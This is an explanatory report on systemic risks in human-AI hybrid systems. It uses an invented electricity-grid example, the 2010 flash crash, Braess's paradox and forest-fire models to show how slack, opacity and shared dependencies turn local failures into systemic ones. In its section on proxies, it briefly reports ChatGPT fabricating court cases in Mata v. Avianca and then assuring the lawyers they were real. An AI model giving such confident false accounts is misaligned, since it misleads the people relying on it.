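# Systemic risks of human-AI hybrid systems: how to find, measure and contain them

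## What human-AI hybrid systems are and how their failures become systemic

A human-AI hybrid system consists of the people and AI that together produce decisions or actions, and the rules that connect them. These rules determine who sees the AI's output, who may overrule it and how much time that person has to do so.

Hospitals, banks, control rooms and software teams all contain such systems, but the human's role varies considerably. In a bank, a model may score a loan application and recommend refusal, and a loan officer, who sees every decision, then approves or overturns it. In a chemical plant, software may adjust temperatures and flows all day while an operator watches the screens, seeing mainly what the alarms pick out, and steps in when something looks wrong. In a software company, one engineer may oversee several AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.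 One agent writes code, another tests it and another puts it into service, each working from the previous agent's output, and the engineer may see only the final result. The reviewer is whoever checks or approves the AI's output.

Testing the AI model alone leaves out most of a human-AI hybrid system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, counts institutions, infrastructure and incentives as components alongside the AI and the people, because institutions assign authority, infrastructure carries out the actions and incentives shape deployment. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk evaluation, describes how a highly reliable AI can produce a culture of complacency when its operators are untrained and inattentive. An assessor who looked only at the AI would rate it well and miss the harm, which comes from combining it with those operators.

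### When a failure is systemic

A component failure stays in the part where it began. If a bank's model for assessing applications goes offline for an afternoon and officers read them by hand, the result is little more than a backlog. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure impairs a whole system or several connected ones. The same outage becomes systemic if the bank no longer employs anyone who can judge an application, or if twenty banks rent the same model.

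*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines a systemic risk as the risk of an event that significantly impairs a socio-technical system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The definition covers both sudden failures, such as a blackout, and slow erosion, such as the polarisation that the paper attributes partly to social media ranking. The paper deals with risks that emerge when several AI agents interact, whereas many hybrid systems contain one model and many people. It also warns that these risks depend on the domain. An attack on network devices can black out a power grid almost at once, but the same attack would affect a gas network more slowly because there is still gas in the pipes.

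A system can fail even when none of its components has. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced spurious signals, which engineers regarded as normal, as they deployed during descent. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut the engines down too early. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) use this case in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* to distinguish reliability (a component does what its specification requires) from safety (freedom from unacceptable losses). A system can have high calculated reliability and still be unsafe. For nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design, they note, the calculated mean time between failures is 10,000 years.

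Their other case, the Zeebrugge ferry accident, is probably the closer precedent for hybrid systems. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be correct within its own limits, but nobody knew how their choices would interact with the rest. A company that deploys AI divides decisions similarly among the team that builds the model, the staff who use it and the managers who set the budget. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this school of safety engineering to AI, argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safe with making it work better.

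### Four electricity operators: an invented example

In this invented example, four electricity operators, A, B, C and D, serve neighbouring regions, each with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts (MW). Supply has to match demand from minute to minute, so every operator keeps some generating capacity in reserve. At each operator, an AI program forecasts the next day's demand, and a human dispatcher uses the forecast to schedule which power stations run and how much reserve stands by. A, B and C buy their forecasts from the same supplier. D built its own program, but all four programs use temperature data from the same weather service.

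Power lines join the regions, so an operator that runs short of power can import it from a neighbour. Dispatchers arrange this over a telephone and data network, which also brings them measurements from lines and power stations. The network's own sites need electricity, and their batteries last four hours.

Before the AI was introduced, forecasts were off by up to 90 MW and each operator held 100 MW in reserve. Now the errors rarely exceed 50 MW, and each operator holds 60 MW and saves the cost of the other 40 MW.

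### The failure modes and how they join

That saving may be sensible, or it may be local over-optimisation, which means improving one part by its own measure until the whole becomes worse or more fragile. The saving removes slack, the spare capacity, time, stock or staff that absorbs a shock. *Going Solid* (2005), a paper on patient safety, applies a "law of stretched systems" to hospitals. Under this law, every system runs at its capacity, and as soon as new technology improves it, people use the improvement to do more work. A hospital that works this way has no empty beds when its surgical intensive care unit fills up.

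Opacity means that the people responsible cannot see how an output arose or what depends on it. What depends on the output may well matter more for systemic risk. In the invented example, each operator's emergency plan lists imports from its neighbours. Nobody has compared the four plans, so nobody has noticed that they all rely on reserves the operators have cut.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system does not flag, despite contrary evidence. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Experiments can measure how far reviewers fall short of this. Reviewers can also gradually stop checking, because a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to look normal when nothing bad happens each time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes this concept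 from research on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. For example, a dispatcher who skips a check on three hundred days without incident comes to believe that skipping it is fine. Deskilling may follow, as people lose the ability to do or judge a task that a machine now does.

Backups help only if they do not fail along with the thing they back up. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a model, supplier, data source or assumption. *Challenger* had a second O-ring (a rubber seal) behind the first, but when the first failed, it led the second to fail too. According to Leveson and colleagues, the spare seal had also helped convince managers that a cold-weather launch was safe.

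Finally, failures can cascade, meaning that one part's failure causes others to fail. Engineers have formal models of this process. Tight coupling speeds it up because disturbances pass between parts before anyone can intervene. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes one route for a cascade, in which the biased output of one model becomes the input of others. It adds that technical homogenisation, the widespread use of the same technology, makes cascades worse.

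On a hypothetical January evening, the weather service's temperatures are several degrees too high, so all four demand forecasts are 80 MW too low. Each operator has only 60 MW in reserve, which leaves it 20 MW short, and it turns to neighbours who are short as well. The dispatchers had reason to doubt the forecast that morning, when there was frost on the control room windows, but it had been right for two years. To protect the rest of the grid, the operators cut off power to some districts. Telephone and data sites there switch to batteries, and if the outage lasts longer than four hours, the dispatchers begin to lose the connections they need to organise the recovery.

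None of these steps is certain. With the old 100 MW, each operator would have covered the error with 20 MW to spare. One sceptical dispatcher who had scheduled extra capacity might have had enough to lend.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such chains. His work on it began in 1979, when he was asked for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and grew into his 1984 book, as *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recounts. The explanation relies on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. Tight coupling means that a process, once in motion, has to finish within a certain time, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a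 US health agency's summary of the book. When a system has both properties, the effects of an unexpected interaction can spread through it before anyone understands what has happened.

Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system, however rarely it happens. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, another summary, distinguishes normal accidents from ordinary component-failure accidents by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures. Perrow argued in his *Normal Accidents* that the usual remedy, extra warnings and safeguards, adds complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. He preferred modular designs, in which a failure stays inside its module, and thought that society should abandon some systems that it cannot divide up and that could fail catastrophically.

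Perrow did not attribute every disaster to structure. He called an accident normal only if everyone involved had tried hard to play safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and also Fukushima, where the utility chose to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. An assessor needs to make the same distinction, because modular design does not stop managers from ignoring warnings.

The main reply came from research on high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that do hazardous work with very few accidents, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and colleagues later condensed the findings into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. These organisations also make more than one person responsible for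 the same task. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft.

Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's scheme predicts accident rates badly. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely, while refineries and chemical plants, which belong to his supposedly safer category of manufacturing, have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accident rate. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations because of their good records, and so could not show that the organisations' habits produced those records. Those organisations also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. A hybrid system whose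 supplier replaces the model several times a year is far from meeting these conditions.

Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. If they are right, risk depends on particular connections within a system rather than on its industry, such as whether a forecast goes straight into the schedule or waits an hour for a dispatcher.

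The same paper explains when a person on the spot can safely overrule a plan. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, because aborting leads to a safe state and the sailor needs no wider knowledge. But a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. In the invented example, a dispatcher who distrusts the forecast can schedule more reserve as safely as the sailor can abort a landing, but importing power is more like the pilot's decision, since the neighbour may be about to need that power.

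### The August 2026 taxonomy

Perrow and his critics wrote mostly about plants, aircraft and ships. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed research on people who work with AI in media, management, education and science, healthcare, and defence. They divide the collaboration into four stages:

- Task allocation, when an organisation divides the work. People judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly, and so delegate the wrong things.
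- Interaction, when people interpret the AI's outputs. Long explanations, or several agents at once, can overwhelm them.
- Feedback, when people adjust their trust to experience. This goes wrong if the AI gives no usable sign of its uncertainty, or if it produces so many warnings that people ignore them.
- Adoption, over months and years, when skills fade and responsibility blurs.

Across these stages they find six clusters of risk, and they propose that one can set off another.

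| Risk cluster | What goes wrong | What it may set off |
|---|---|---|
| Trust miscalibration | People approve outputs unchecked, or reject a good system after one visible error | Prolonged over-reliance, and then capability erosion |
| Cognitive burden | Checking, explanations and alerts demand more attention than people have | Mental shortcuts, and so automation bias |
| Accountability gap | Nobody is sure who owns the decision | People stop taking responsibility and defer to the AI |
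| Capability erosion | People lose skills that they no longer practise | More dependence on the AI, and anxiety |
| Goal misalignment | The AI optimises a measure that departs from human values or professional norms | People adopt the AI's criteria and criticise its output less |
| AI anxiety and technostress | Fear of replacement and constant change exhaust the staff | More delegation to the AI as a way of coping |

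Some of these links form a loop. Staff who lose skill grow anxious, hand more work to the AI, and lose more skill. The links also suggest why reducing one risk can increase another. Detailed explanations, meant to make an AI transparent, add to the reviewer's burden and can increase automation bias. Procedures that force people to think before they accept a recommendation may reduce that bias but also add work and frustration.

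All this is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues call their framework "inherently theoretical" and the strength and direction of its links "largely untested". The research behind it relies on short laboratory studies, although deskilling may take months or years to appear, and most of it comes from Western, well-resourced institutions. An assessor can use the table to choose questions, but has no grounds for using it to predict which risks will trigger others. The framework also covers only cascades between problems in human-AI teamwork, with no cluster for a shared supplier or for a power cut that disables the telephones.

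### The order of an assessment

An assessor first decides what to count as part of the system. This includes the people, the AI, the rules, and any outside supplier or network they cannot do without. For the four invented operators, the system includes the weather service and the telephone company, though neither makes decisions about electricity. The assessor then runs the checks in the order in which a failure would build up.

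1. Does any part's own target reward it for using up slack that others rely on?
2. Who can see how the AI's output arose and what depends on it?
3. Do the reviewers catch the AI's errors under working conditions?
4. Do their skills, their trust and their freedom to overrule hold up over the years?
5. Which safeguards share a model, a supplier, a data source or an assumption?
6. Where could a failure cross into another organisation or infrastructure, and how fast?

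The order matters because an early answer changes how the assessor should interpret a later test. Suppose a dispatcher relies on imports that do not exist. If the dispatcher's screen does not show the neighbours' reserves, the problem is opacity, and more training will not fix it. If all four dispatchers check their forecasts against the same weather service, four good results in a test of reviewers provide little more evidence than one. With these answers, the assessor can compare the system with real outages, judge how severe a failure could become and choose measures to contain it, including a fallback, which is a way of keeping the service running without the AI or the failed component.

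## Checking whether local objectives remove the whole system's slack

Pursuing an objective can use up slack even when every report on it shows progress. In the invented example, each of the four electricity operators met its cost target by cutting its reserve. An assessor who interviewed the four managers separately would hear about four successes. The assessor has to ask what each target leaves out, and what happens when everyone meets their target at once.

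Local improvements can damage the whole system in three ways. They may produce savings for one person by burdening another. They may improve a measure without advancing the goal behind it. Or they may protect against familiar shocks while increasing exposure to unfamiliar ones. These problems can occur together, but they need different fixes. For instance, a better measure will not change the behaviour of a manager whose savings burden someone else.

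### Costs that fall on others

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow down every driver in a network. In the standard version of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, so Start to B takes 45 minutes and B to End takes T/100 minutes.

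The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can get from Start to B through A in at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers do the same, compared with 45 minutes on the wide road. Getting from A to End by the link and the narrow road also takes at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the other wide road. So every driver uses both narrow roads, each of which now carries 4,000 cars, and the trip takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

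No driver has made a mistake here. The first one to use the link cuts their own trip from 65 minutes to about 40, and delays each of the 2,000 drivers already on the road from B to End by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total. That is still a net gain, but the saving shrinks and the delay grows as more drivers switch. The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes and delays the others by about 40 minutes in total. Software that finds each driver the fastest route would not prevent this, and would probably make it happen sooner.

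The people harmed by a system may not be the ones who use it. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) conclude that the environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while the benefits go to a few well-resourced actors. They base this on a narrative literature review, illustrated with six interviews, so their work is better at describing how the harm arises than at measuring it. They also report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable power. An efficiency target would have shown improvement over those years even as emissions rose.

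### A measure that parts from the goal

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy, a measure that stands in for something harder to observe, may follow the real goal closely until people aim at the proxy. They then find ways to improve it without advancing the goal. An organisation can harm itself in this way without harming anyone else.

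Suppose, in the invented example, that operator D is choosing between two versions of its forecasting program. Version one misses demand by 40 MW every day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Version two misses by only 10 MW on 360 days, but on the five most extreme days it forecasts 100 MW too little. D ranks the versions by average error, so version two comes first, with 11 MW against 40. But D wants the forecast to help it avoid shortages. With 60 MW in reserve, D would never run short using version one, but would be 40 MW short on five days a year using version two. Its neighbours are also least likely to have power to lend on those days.

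AI training relies heavily on proxies. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, describes this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. People rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. The score combines accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into a single number, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma argues on philosophical grounds that systems trained this way can never treat any limit as inviolable. An assessor needs only a much weaker claim, that nobody can tell from a high score alone which of the things they care about the system gave up to get it.

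Sarma applies the argument to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were. In Sarma's reading, ChatGPT produced the kind of confident, helpful-looking answer that its training rewarded, and the lawyers mistook it for a fact check.

A more recent dispute concerns decisions about medical care. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a US class action that was before the courts in 2025, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used an AI algorithm to deny claims for care after a hospital stay. They say the algorithm matched patients to statistical patterns and overrode the judgement of the treating doctors. If they are right, the algorithm measured how closely a patient resembled earlier patients, while the goal was to decide what this patient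 needed. The measure would match the needs of typical patients but not those of unusual ones, who may need the care most. Even with a perfect measure of need, however, an insurer could still have a financial reason to refuse claims. An assessor would have to find out whether the measure or the financial motive caused any wrongful denials, because a more accurate algorithm would only correct the measure.

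### Protection against expected shocks

A system can also become fragile when its designers bear all the costs themselves and measure exactly what they care about. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show this with a simple model of a forest. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is either empty or holds one tree. A spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring sites, and if it hits an empty site, nothing burns. The yield Y is what remains on average:

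Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of sites with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that one spark burns.

If trees stand at random, planting more of them raises the yield only up to a critical density. Around that point, separate clusters join into one that spans the forest, and a single spark can destroy most of it. Choosing where to plant each tree can raise the yield much further. Carlson and Doyle assume that sparks are common in one corner and rare elsewhere, and they use an algorithm that adds one tree at a time wherever it increases the expected yield most. This produces a dense forest of compact blocks separated by empty strips that act as firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The blocks are smaller where sparks are more common.

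This forest tolerates the sparks its designer expected, but Carlson and Doyle found that it is extremely sensitive to anything else. A single tree in a firebreak lets the fire spread to the next block. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more frequent than small ones, because a spark is most likely to land in the biggest blocks, which the designer saw no reason to divide.

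The trade-off is easy to calculate for a smaller invented forest with two stands of 60 trees. The forester can afford four firebreaks. Each one adds a block to the stand it is in, and the blocks within a stand are equal in size. Sparks hit the east stand 95% of the time. The best plan puts all four firebreaks there, which makes five blocks of 12 trees and leaves the west stand undivided. The expected loss per fire is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 60 = 14.4 trees. Two firebreaks in each stand would make blocks of 20 trees, so each fire would destroy 20. But if the climate changes and sparks hit both stands equally often, the optimised forest loses 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 60 = 36 trees per fire, while the evenly divided one still loses 20.

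Carlson and Doyle call such states highly optimised tolerance. They also found that fire sizes in their designed forests follow a power law, so very large fires, though rare, are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* disputes how much this explains, arguing that a generalised version of the model yields a power law only if one assumes other power laws first. This objection does not apply to the fragility, and Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of these states. They also warn that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, so an assessor cannot use it to estimate how often a power grid or a hospital will fail.

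It suggests asking the four operators where they kept spare capacity for unusual days. Their forecasting programs learned mostly from ordinary days, and the operators sized their reserves to the errors that remained.

### The reserve calculation

The four invented operators together held 4 × 100 = 400 MW before the cut and now hold 4 × 60 = 240 MW. We assume that the lines between the regions can carry whatever the operators want to share.

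Each of the four operators tests its reserve by assuming that a power station in its own region fails and leaves it 150 MW short. It has 60 MW of its own and needs another 90 MW from its three neighbours, which have 180 MW between them. Every operator therefore passes the test with 90 MW to spare.

Then a heatwave arrives, air conditioners run everywhere, and all four regions are 90 MW short at the same time. Together they need 360 MW. The old reserve would have covered this with 40 MW left over, but the new one leaves them 120 MW short. The number of regions in trouble at once makes all the difference:

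| Regions short by 90 MW | Total need | With the old 400 MW | With the new 240 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 MW | 310 MW to spare | 150 MW to spare |
| Two | 180 MW | 220 MW to spare | 60 MW to spare |
| Three | 270 MW | 130 MW to spare | 30 MW short |
| Four | 360 MW | 40 MW to spare | 120 MW short |

Each operator tests its own region against a 150 MW shortfall, which is harsher for that region than the heatwave. The region passes because the test assumes that neighbouring regions have no shortfall.

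The likelihood of the bottom two rows depends almost entirely on whether the regions run short for the same reason. Suppose each region is 90 MW short on one day in a hundred. If the shortfalls were independent, three or more regions would run short together about once in 690 years, and cutting the reserve would look like a very good decision. If the same weather causes all the shortfalls, they coincide every time, on three or four days a year. A shared forecast supplier could have the same effect.

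No single operator caused the problem either. If only A had cut its reserve, the four would still have held 360 MW, exactly enough for the heatwave. Each operator could have proved that its own cut was harmless by assuming that the others would stay at 100 MW. The second cut creates a shortage of 40 MW, and the fourth increases the shortage from 80 to 120 MW. If all four regions share the shortage equally, the fourth operator's customers lose 10 of the additional 40 MW and the neighbours' customers lose the other 30, while the operator keeps the whole saving. The same arithmetic applies to the last driver to switch in Braess's network.

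### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a financial market, the slack is liquidity, the supply of people and programs ready to buy when others want to sell. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, much of it disappeared from US markets within minutes. Leading share indices fell by 5 to 6%, with no news to explain the drop, and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

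According to the report's executive summary, investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. This was an ordinary hedge to protect shares the company already owned. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

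The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb before the price dropped. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

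This sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs based on price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. But individual shares were still falling, and the trading firms' own safeguards made this worse. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could find out what was happening. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed buyers when sellers needed them most. Some firms went back to manual trading and could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40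 p.m., some at a penny and some at $100,000.

How much of this the selling program caused is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and the rest later.

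CME Group's percentages are small partly because they are shares of total volume. When traders pass the same contracts back and forth, total volume rises and everyone else's share falls. The regulators also counted net sales by "fundamental" sellers, those who were changing their position rather than trading in and out. These sales came to just over 80,000 contracts up to 2:45 p.m., and the program's 35,000 were roughly two-fifths of that.

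*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examined the E-mini transactions of every trading account on that day and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. These firms had never had much capacity to absorb selling. Over the four days, the combined net holdings of all short-term intermediaries did not exceed 6,000 contracts, and the program had 75,000 to sell. No one in the E-mini market was obliged to keep buying. The regulators had drawn on an early version of this paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

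The US government later blamed a second seller. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had placed large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out, a practice called spoofing. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed the order book to the millisecond in *The Flash Crash* (2016), and they think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. The orders were far from the current price, and imbalances at that distance had almost no effect on later prices.

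Aldrich and his co-authors find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, though they stress that nobody can rerun the day to test it. Their draft also describes an anomaly that might be a cause or only a symptom. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large index fund reached the market later and later. The recovery started soon after the delay passed 90 seconds, when the late reports began to be labeled as delayed.

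Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers another explanation. Traders normally keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another, and the paper reports "suggestive evidence" that this activity broke down, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. According to an account of the research on INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

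The selling program was probably one cause among several, since it sold into a market that had already lost more than half of its usual buyers. An assessor could have criticised its settings without knowing any of this, because the program needed liquidity to sell and nothing in its objective made it slow down as it used that liquidity up.

### When optimisation adds resilience

Optimisation can also make a system more resilient if the objective covers the whole system. In Carlson and Doyle's model, fires in a designed forest are on average much smaller than fires in a random forest with the same number of trees. Braess's free link can help too, if its use is limited. A planner who sent only 500 of the 4,000 drivers over it would cut the average trip to 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link existed. The 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5. The others would want to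 use the link too, so the planner would need a toll or a rule to keep them off it.

The four operators could do something similar. If one program set the reserves for all four regions and had to cover a 90 MW shortfall in every region at once, it would set 90 MW for each, or 360 MW in total. That keeps a quarter of the saving and covers the heatwave. The AI's better forecasts would then let the operators hold less reserve without giving up protection.

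A system-wide objective accounts for burdens that fall on others, but it does not protect against a shock that its designers left out. Carlson and Doyle's designer was already optimising the whole forest, and the forest still became fragile. The program can allow for the heatwave only if somebody has thought to include it. Carlson and Doyle mention the usual engineering remedy, which is to accept a somewhat lower yield in return for a margin against design flaws and surprises.

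That margin costs money, and cutting slack is sometimes right. If the heatwave comes once in ten years and lasts three hours, customers might prefer a short power cut to paying for 120 MW of idle plant for the whole decade. They might not if the power cut also took down the telephone network. Either choice could be reasonable, but in the invented example nobody has considered whether the margin is worth its cost to all four regions together.

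### What to check

The assessor should start by listing objectives. Targets in a business plan are easy to find, but others are in software settings, supplier contracts and bonus schemes. In the flash crash, the key objective was a setting in a trading program. For each one, the assessor writes down what it leaves out and who would bear the loss on a very bad day. The first two rows below come from the invented example.

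| Who | Objective | What it leaves out | Who bears the rare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each electricity operator | Cheaper reserve | The neighbours' need for the same reserve | Customers in all four regions |
| The forecast supplier | Lower average error | The size of errors on extreme days | The operators and their customers |
| The fund that sold on 6 May 2010 | Selling at 9% of volume | The price, and how many real buyers were left | The fund, and others who sold near the bottom |
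| The trading firms that paused | Limiting their own losses | That other firms would pause too | Investors whose orders found no buyers |

The last column needs care because the rules for sharing a loss may help some people and not others. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., so an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price got no relief.

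Next, the assessor tests every part of the system against the same bad day at once, which the four operators never did. It also helps to change the assumptions slightly, for example by making the heatwave longer or moving it to a month when power stations are closed for maintenance. Carlson and Doyle suggest that if a small change like this produces a radically different result, the system is probably highly optimised, and the assessor should then look harder for shocks that its designers did not consider.

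The remaining check is for shared buffers that nobody owns. These are hard to see in any one organisation's documents, since each organisation lists the buffer as something it can use. The assessor can find them by adding up the claims and comparing the total with what exists. In the invented example, each of the four operators plans to use its own 60 MW and 180 MW from its neighbours in an emergency. The plans add up to 960 MW of cover, but the operators have only 240 MW between them.

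## Finding out who can see what the system is doing

In the invented example, the four electricity operators' emergency plans relied on 720 MW that did not exist, and nobody noticed because nobody could see all four plans. This is a case of opacity. Opacity can affect the model (why did it give this output?), the organisation (who decided, and on what information?) or the connections (what else depends on this?). An assessor who treats these as one problem will probably recommend a better explanation of the model, which helps only with the first question.

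### What people cannot see

In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret, the people affected may lack the expertise to read it, or it may be so complex that even its developers, with full access, cannot follow how it weighs its inputs. These problems need different remedies. A contract can give an auditor access to a secret program, but the auditor must also be able to read code, and even a trained auditor with full access may be unable to follow a complex model.

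In the invented example, operators A, B and C cannot inspect their forecasting program because the supplier keeps it secret. Operator D owns its program, but its dispatchers are not programmers, and its programmers cannot tell why the program forecast 920 MW rather than 950 MW.

An organisation can be opaque even to its own staff. Suppose A's procedure requires "operations" to review the reserve in unusual weather, and the dispatcher and the planning department each think this means the other. Ahmed and colleagues warn of similar confusion when a system's design leaves it unclear whether a person or the AI has the authority to decide. They also describe staff who do unrecorded extra work to make up for poor coordination. This keeps the service running but can hide the fault from anyone able to fix it. If a dispatcher quietly adds 20 MW on every cold morning, managers see that the reserve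 is always sufficient and may cut it again.

People who understand their own part of a system perfectly may still not see how it connects to the rest. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody can deduce from the parts alone. They conclude that assessors have to judge effects across the whole system. Chains of AI agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. Errors can grow as they pass from one agent to the next, and the engineer in charge may be unable to tell which agent made the first mistake.

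On the invented January evening when all four forecasts are 80 MW too low, each gap causes its own trouble:

| What nobody can see | Why detection is late | Why diagnosis stalls | Why responsibility blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: why the forecast is low | A wrong forecast looks like a right one until demand rises | Staff cannot tell a bad input from a bad program | The supplier blames the temperatures and the operator blames the program |
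| Organisation: who should have raised the reserve | Each department thinks another is checking | Nobody wrote down the reasons for choosing 60 MW | The dispatcher signed a schedule based on someone else's number |
| Connections: who else counts on the same reserves | Each operator's own figures look normal | Each operator investigates only its own shortage | Every operator followed its own plan |

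Operators find the first of these faults within a day, when they compare the forecast with actual demand. The last can stay hidden for years, because the plans conflict only when several regions run short at the same time.

### An explained model in an opaque system

Suppose that D replaces its program with a formula that any dispatcher can check by hand:

forecast in MW = 600 + 20 × (15 − T)

Here T is the weather service's temperature forecast for the evening, in degrees Celsius. On the January evening the true temperature is −5 °C and demand is 600 + 20 × 20 = 1,000 MW. The weather service has predicted −1 °C, so the formula gives 600 + 20 × 16 = 920 MW.

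D's dispatcher has a complete and truthful explanation of the forecast. It helps by showing the one input worth checking, and a thermometer outside the window would reveal the error. But the dispatcher doesn't know that A, B and C use the same temperatures, or that all three plan to borrow D's reserve. The formula also doesn't show who decided that 60 MW was enough.

A model that nobody can explain may be acceptable in a system where people can see everything else. If dispatchers compared every forecast with a second forecast based on different data, and knew what their neighbours could really spare, they could catch many errors without learning how the model works.

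### How explanations affect reviewers

Explanations are the usual remedy for an opaque model, in the hope that reviewers who read the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, explaining it to only some of them, and counting how often each group follows the wrong advice. They call following wrong advice over-reliance, a form of automation bias.

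Some explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 82.8% of those that came with one. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. With explanations, fewer people would have asked a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong (27.6%, down from 65.3%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation, but accuracy did not change significantly.

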